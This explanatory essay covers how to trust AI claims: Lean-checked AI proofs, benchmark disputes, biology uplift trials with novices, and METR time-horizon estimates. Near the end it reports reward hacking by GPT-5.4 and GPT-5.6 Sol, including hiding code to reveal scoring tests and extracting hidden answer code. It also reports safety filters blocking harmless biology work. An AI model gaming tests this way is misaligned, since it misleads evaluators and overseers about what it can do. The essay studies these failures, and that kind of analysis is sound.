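Lean's kernel checks a proof without using any information about where it came from. A model may have found the proof by luck or after many failed attempts, and its developer may have strong reasons to exaggerate, but neither affects whether the proof passes. The reader still has to trust the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

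Lean's kernel checks the logic of a proof, so a dishonest prover would attack something else. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the main tricks and how Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, blocks them. A prover might prove a theorem that only resembles the real one, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, so Comparator requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy. A prover might also assume the result as an extra axiom, or leave a gap with Lean's placeholder word "sorry". Comparator rules out both by permitting only Lean's three standard axioms. It also replays the whole proof through the kernel in a sealed environment, in case the prover switched off the original check. Readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment.

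Checking proofs in ordinary prose takes far more work. OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. For the next round of that challenge, the organisers recruited thirty referees to judge 39 submissions from four AI systems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers would have to repeat the effort for each new system.

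### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the problem people care about. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124 on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was faithful and that the problem had not already been solved in the literature.

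Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, then confirmed that the proof was correct but explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two obscure 1997 problem collections, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who found that Erdős had left a key hypothesis out of the easier version, making it a consequence of a known result. The Lean statement therefore matched a problem Erdős had published, and the mistake was probably his. But people who read that AI had solved a problem open for 30 years would have overestimated the system, and no proof checker could have corrected that impression.

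Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, those nine statements covered seven problems, and the system had unambiguously solved only four of those problems. The answer to one of the other three depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended.

The safest remedy is for an expert to choose or check the formal statement before any model attempts the proof. For the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures. Volunteers and researchers had already put 50 into a public library of formal statements. Where the library had several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

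### The proofs of 2026

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an unreleased version of its Astra model had solved ten problems with no progress on their main questions for at least a decade. They ranged from packing spheres in high dimensions to the mathematics behind some forms of encryption. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the company published 249 pages of manuscripts, the model's accounts of its reasoning, and complete Lean proofs of all ten. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes.

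The model had also translated its own arguments into Lean, with some help from OpenAI's staff, so the formal statements came from the same source as the proofs. The release made these statements fairly easy to inspect. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary by the technology company noze, describes an index that gives the exact Lean names of twelve main results, so a specialist can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The index listed the results as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them and peer review had not yet begun. For an earlier result, in May, OpenAI had sent the proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper.

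Specialists began studying the August results once they were public. One of the ten extends a theorem about quantum games that Henry Yuen proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version existed, and expected to need some time to digest it. Yuen also recognised that the argument began where the 2016 paper had stopped, and this kind of recognition connects a formal result to the problem people had been working on.

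In October, OpenAI's models proved Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. The proof also settles two other central problems of analysis, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the model generated the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI put both on GitHub and left researchers to examine and explain them.

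OpenAI handled another result in the same release differently. Its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. The company published a Lean proof and also asked selected experts to verify and explain the result. They included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, and few people are better placed to judge whether a formal statement captures it. However, AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI set up to advise it, recommends against giving selected people early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists "borrowed reputation" among the panel's reasons. The worry is fair, because readers may take a famous name as a guarantee of the whole result. Lean's kernel has already checked the logic, and any specialist could check the statement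 using the public files.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in the series, with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a conventional paper. No human could read that much, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and the next day declared "full confidence" in the proof. Readers can check the statement of the hypothesis without reading any of the proof, because Mathlib already contained a definition only a few lines long, which they can compare with a textbook.

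Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The result implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which differs from the determinant only in the signs of its terms. Anthropic published a 70-page paper that named an internal Claude model as its author, a Lean version, and instructions for checking it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof passed three independently written checkers.

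NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Lean checks only the statements encoded in its files, which might not capture everything in the paper. OpenAI released its version about six hours later, and RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes that the two proofs differ in approach. Readers can also check the translation into formal statements by comparing the rival companies' versions of the conjecture.

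### What a proof shows about the model

Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not who found it, so readers must rely on the developer's account of whether a model found it and how much help the model had. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people prepared the manuscripts together with the model but that the system generated the mathematical arguments. For the hardest problems, human help can't be the whole explanation, since a mathematician who already knew how to prove VP ≠ VNP would have published the proof. But an expert can guide a model without knowing the answer, and it is unclear how much Alpöge contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

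In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao complained that most evidence of this kind does not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and they haven't published the prompts, which people may have used to guide the search.

For the August release, OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the announcement, read this as the cost of each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The resources needed for a success can also vary enormously. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports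 that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, took more than 10,000 AI agents, 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens.

*FrontierMath Erdős* includes information that the announcements leave out. Its 68 conjectures were all open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them in advance, judging that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with no human guidance and limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, cites Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

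Failures under these conditions are weak evidence of what a model cannot do. When Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more conjectures, including Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which it disproved for $405. On two of the three, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that fails a problem three times could still have a success rate on it as high as 63%. The further attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000 for five solutions, and 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures solved none of them.

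A model may also find a correct argument but fail to put it into Lean, because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. The low score therefore understates mathematical ability. It is also out of date, since OpenAI began training a newer model on 28 August and within a month announced that the model had solved more than 100 open problems.

After OpenAI announced many results without details, the advisory panel surveyed mathematicians about the announcement and proposed rules for such releases. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks developers to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, together with a formal proof and a file for Comparator where possible. It also asks developers who release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many of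 similar difficulty their models failed to solve. Outsiders could then calculate a success rate, but they would have to trust the developer's count of failures, because a failed attempt leaves no proof to check.

The panel also wants developers to pay for the work of understanding the proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the formal libraries. Understanding a proof matters even when nobody doubts the result. For example, Bloom's attempts to understand the disproof of problem 1 led to a more natural account of the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

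### The FrontierMath affair

A dispute from early 2025 shows how much harder a score is to trust than a proof. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced the original FrontierMath, several hundred difficult problems with answers that a program could check. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that models could not learn them in training. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the benchmark's problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

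On the day of the announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January, it became clear that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted the group should have been more open. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material, and that Epoch would keep a separate set of problems that the company could not see.

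Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check, so the funding and access made the score less trustworthy even if OpenAI had complied. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That result didn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

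Later models have far surpassed o3's disputed score, and the newer benchmarks in the series use open problems, which have no answer key for a funder to see. Checking the answers can still be difficult. One of these benchmarks checks solutions with custom programs, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this by requiring Lean proofs. It publishes all its questions, but a developer who studies them in advance still has to solve an open problem. However, a developer could solve one at great expense and train its next model on the proof, which would make that model look better than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends.

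### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to extend this kind of certainty to safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI that provably meets requirements they have set. An untrusted AI could do the hard work of writing a program and proving that it meets the requirements, and, as with Lean, people would only need to trust a simple checker.

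*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out what a safety guarantee for an AI system would need. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and others can check this proof. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a crash.

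A proof about software that steers aircraft might establish that two planes never come within a kilometre of each other if their instruments are accurate to 50 metres and the wind stays below a certain speed. The checker can confirm every step, but somebody has to measure real instruments and winds to find out whether the assumptions hold. Andrew Dickson argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve physical and social systems too complex to model accurately enough.

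Experience with ordinary software supports this reply. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs, found by inspection and testing, in three computer systems whose designers had formally proved them correct. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, wrong assumptions about the unverified software around the proved parts.

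Defenders of the approach can answer that partial guarantees are still valuable. A proof that a program contains no buffer overflows would rule out attacks that exploit them, whoever wrote the program. Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI verification company, wants official tests to include formal checks. Taylor acknowledges, however, that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind mathematics.

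The harms that worry safety researchers most are the hardest to define formally. Buffer overflows have an exact definition, but no one has written a formal statement of what it means for a chatbot to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. Whether the help is useful depends on what the novice already knows, what the model adds and what goes wrong in the laboratory, and researchers can learn these things only by studying people at work.

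## Biological risk and the trials with novices

Many AI developers worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons. This is a claim about uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test safer tasks and infer the risk from the results. They have tested models on virology, asked people to write plans, and had novices do laboratory work with harmless materials. The results become less alarming as the tests get closer to real laboratory work. But the largest laboratory trial was too small to be very reassuring, and it used models that are now well out of date.

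### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, consists of requests for help with practical problems in virology experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that the leading model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even within the experts' own specialities. This shows that the model could provide knowledge an attacker might want, but not that a novice could get at that knowledge or act on it, because experts write such questions and supply the technical terms and relevant details that a novice would have to think of.

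Readers may also struggle to interpret the scores that developers publish. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, sets 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. For their best-documented tests, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria and the Opus 4 report 11 of 23.

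Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same virology score, 59%, on an easier version with one correct answer per question, which hid o3's improvement. On the version SecureBio recommends, where the model has to pick out every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

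None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Secrecy explains some of these omissions, since a sample question or a good prompt might help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts and letting an independent party check the rest. Secrecy seems a weaker reason for omitting the statement about results, which would help an attacker very little.

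### Written plans

In a planning study by the research organisation RAND, teams of three people planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. No team produced a plan that the graders thought likely to succeed, and the chatbots made no significant difference. A team with long experience of language models, which RAND added partway through, scored almost twice as high as comparable teams. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only planning.

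OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of an attack, and graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

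GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, and the company concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold for each from the usual 5% to 0.1%. The company disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

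The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake because it made a real danger easier to miss. Its purpose is to stop researchers from trying many comparisons and reporting the one that came out by luck, but the obvious question in this study from the start was whether the model makes people more accurate. Marcus added that with only 25 people in each group, failing to find a significant effect could not prove that there was none.

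Marcus made two other arguments, which are weaker. The first was that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of the 25 without it. But if GPT-4 made no difference and five experts reached that score, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. The second was that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each task were a separate coin toss. But the same experts did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain better researchers would tend to lead on every one.

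In OpenAI's defence, it made many comparisons, and a claim that GPT-4 helps with a particular stage of an attack needs some correction for that. Singling out total accuracy after seeing the results would also be fishing for a significant result, unless the researchers had named it as the main measure beforehand. Marcus himself recommended a larger study with a single test registered in advance. OpenAI had already accepted much of the underlying complaint. It wrote that standard methods are built to limit false positives, whereas in this field false negatives may do far more harm, and it read its own results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information. A forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, argued that the study was too small to detect a small effect but showed there was no strong one. That conclusion is reasonable for written answers produced within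 five hours.

A different statistical test would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous. A statistically significant gain can be too small to matter, and a trial with 100 people can miss a gain large enough to be dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose assuming danger and testing whether the data rule out an intolerable gain. That would have required researchers to say how large a gain is intolerable, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew.

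By 2025 the models were much better, and written tests gave clearer results. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Most participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

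The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and everyone knew whether they had AI help. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a novice could have done well on many questions by copying the model's answer. Copying an answer is not enough in a laboratory, because somebody still has to keep the cells alive.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

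*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of uplift in physical laboratory work. The study was a randomised controlled trial, the design regulators expect for new drugs. It ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

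The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

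Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome.

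Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) managed it. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

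The researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

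Records of how participants worked suggest why the gains were modest. The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second week and the last, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

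### What the null result can rule out

The trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. The trial would therefore support the claim that the mid-2025 models were within the limit if a policy tolerated anything up to a tripling, but not if it tolerated no more than a doubling.

The researchers planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The work turned out to be much harder than either group expected. At the success rates the researchers observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

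The trial still showed how hard the laboratory work is for novices, which the written tests could not. Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of that alone. Zhang and colleagues, using many of the same models, found that AI multiplied accuracy on computer-based problems by at least 2.6, which is about the upper limit of Hong and colleagues' combined estimate for a laboratory task. The two ratios measure different things, but anyone who had used the first to forecast the second would probably have overestimated the uplift.

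The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have released several generations since. A finding that a model helps novices would probably hold for its successors, but a finding that it doesn't help can stop being true with the next release. Of the obstacles in the trial, errors in genetic sequences look easier for better models to remove. Newer models make such mistakes less often, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology models that already do better. Poor manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle, though users are also learning to get more out of the models. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

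### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial before each release, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Precautionary classification lets them decide without one. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which added filters against dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports knowledge tests, expert red-teaming and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. From these, Anthropic concluded only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for Level 3, which was enough under its policy to require the safeguards.

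OpenAI was moving in the same direction. According to Fortune (2025), its head of safety systems said in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" risk level for biology. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. The next month it treated its new ChatGPT agent as high-risk in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It later gave the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating for cybersecurity.

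When a company "treats" a model as dangerous, it means that the company couldn't rule out the danger. These precautionary labels are easy to misread as findings that the danger exists.

The null result of Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Claude Opus 4, does not show that Anthropic had been too cautious. The trial could not exclude a doubling of novices' success, so it would not have let Anthropic rule out meaningful help.

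However, precaution also hinders legitimate biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, but that the filters still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

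### Anthropic's judgments in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company no longer seriously disputes that its strongest models have CB-1 capabilities, but it has not shown that novices would succeed. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, to develop such weapons.

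The argument has therefore moved to CB-2, the higher level of risk, which has become harder to test for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it reported that its automated biology benchmarks for CB-2 were largely saturated and no longer helped to rule that level out. In a trial of creative biology, people with the model did about twice as well as people without it, though experts judged that no plan was both highly creative and likely to succeed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that some people would call doubled performance substantial uplift.

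Anthropic also changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold, which had referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the revised version requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing a world-leading specialist. In June Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the old wording.

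In September, Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that limited its ability to replace scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

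These decisions apply a lower standard of proof than the one for Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold because it could not rule the capability out. In 2026 it treated the higher threshold as uncrossed on the basis of an uncertain judgment that the model falls short. Anthropic can cite specific failures as evidence for that judgment, and it has kept strong safeguards in place. But the 2025 rule, applied strictly, would have required it to rule CB-2 out, and "some uncertainty" suggests that it could not.

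Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic tested the model by having teams use it on difficult research problems, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants on that problem, 13 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Both figures are people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had measured this with a control group.

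Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Reed and colleagues had looked for the same information in the three model reports from 2025 and found it in none of them.

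## METR's time-horizon estimates and what a capability score depends on

The biology trial could report the share of people who finished the work, a result anyone can understand. Most capability tests produce only a percentage score on a set of problems, which means little to a reader who hasn't seen them. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes.

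*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports METR's estimates for GPT-4 (2023) as four minutes and for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) as 12 hours. People on all sides now cite the chart of these estimates when they argue about how soon AI will do skilled work unaided.

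### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

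The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, with software tools and a limit on tokens and time. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, whatever the value of k.

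Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The best-fitting curve has a k of about 1.1 and a horizon of two hours, although the model never attempted a two-hour task. On the same curve, the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is only 34 minutes. If a reviewer found that the model had cheated in two of its successes on four-hour tasks and in its only success on a 16-hour task, counting those three of the 40 attempts as failures would cut the two-hour horizon by a third, to about 79 minutes.

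A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

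A time-horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical online post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It had solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole curve down. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling on METR's chart need not mean steady progress in ability.

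The estimates are least certain for the best models, because those models fail too few tasks to show the task length at which their success rate drops. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks it was using.

### Successes gained by cheating

A model reward hacks when it gets credit on a test through a shortcut instead of doing the work. OpenAI's guidance *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives an example from METR's work on GPT-5.4. The model's raw results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

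A month later, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

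| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

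How to score a cheating attempt depends on what the estimate is for. An employer who wants working software should count it as a failure. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the usual rule of counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. For someone worried about computer break-ins, a model that gets into a hidden test suite has demonstrated a relevant skill. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have obtained a different figure from the same model.

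METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it. To accept it, a reader had to trust OpenAI's numbers and assume that the model followed the trend.

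### How much effort testers allow

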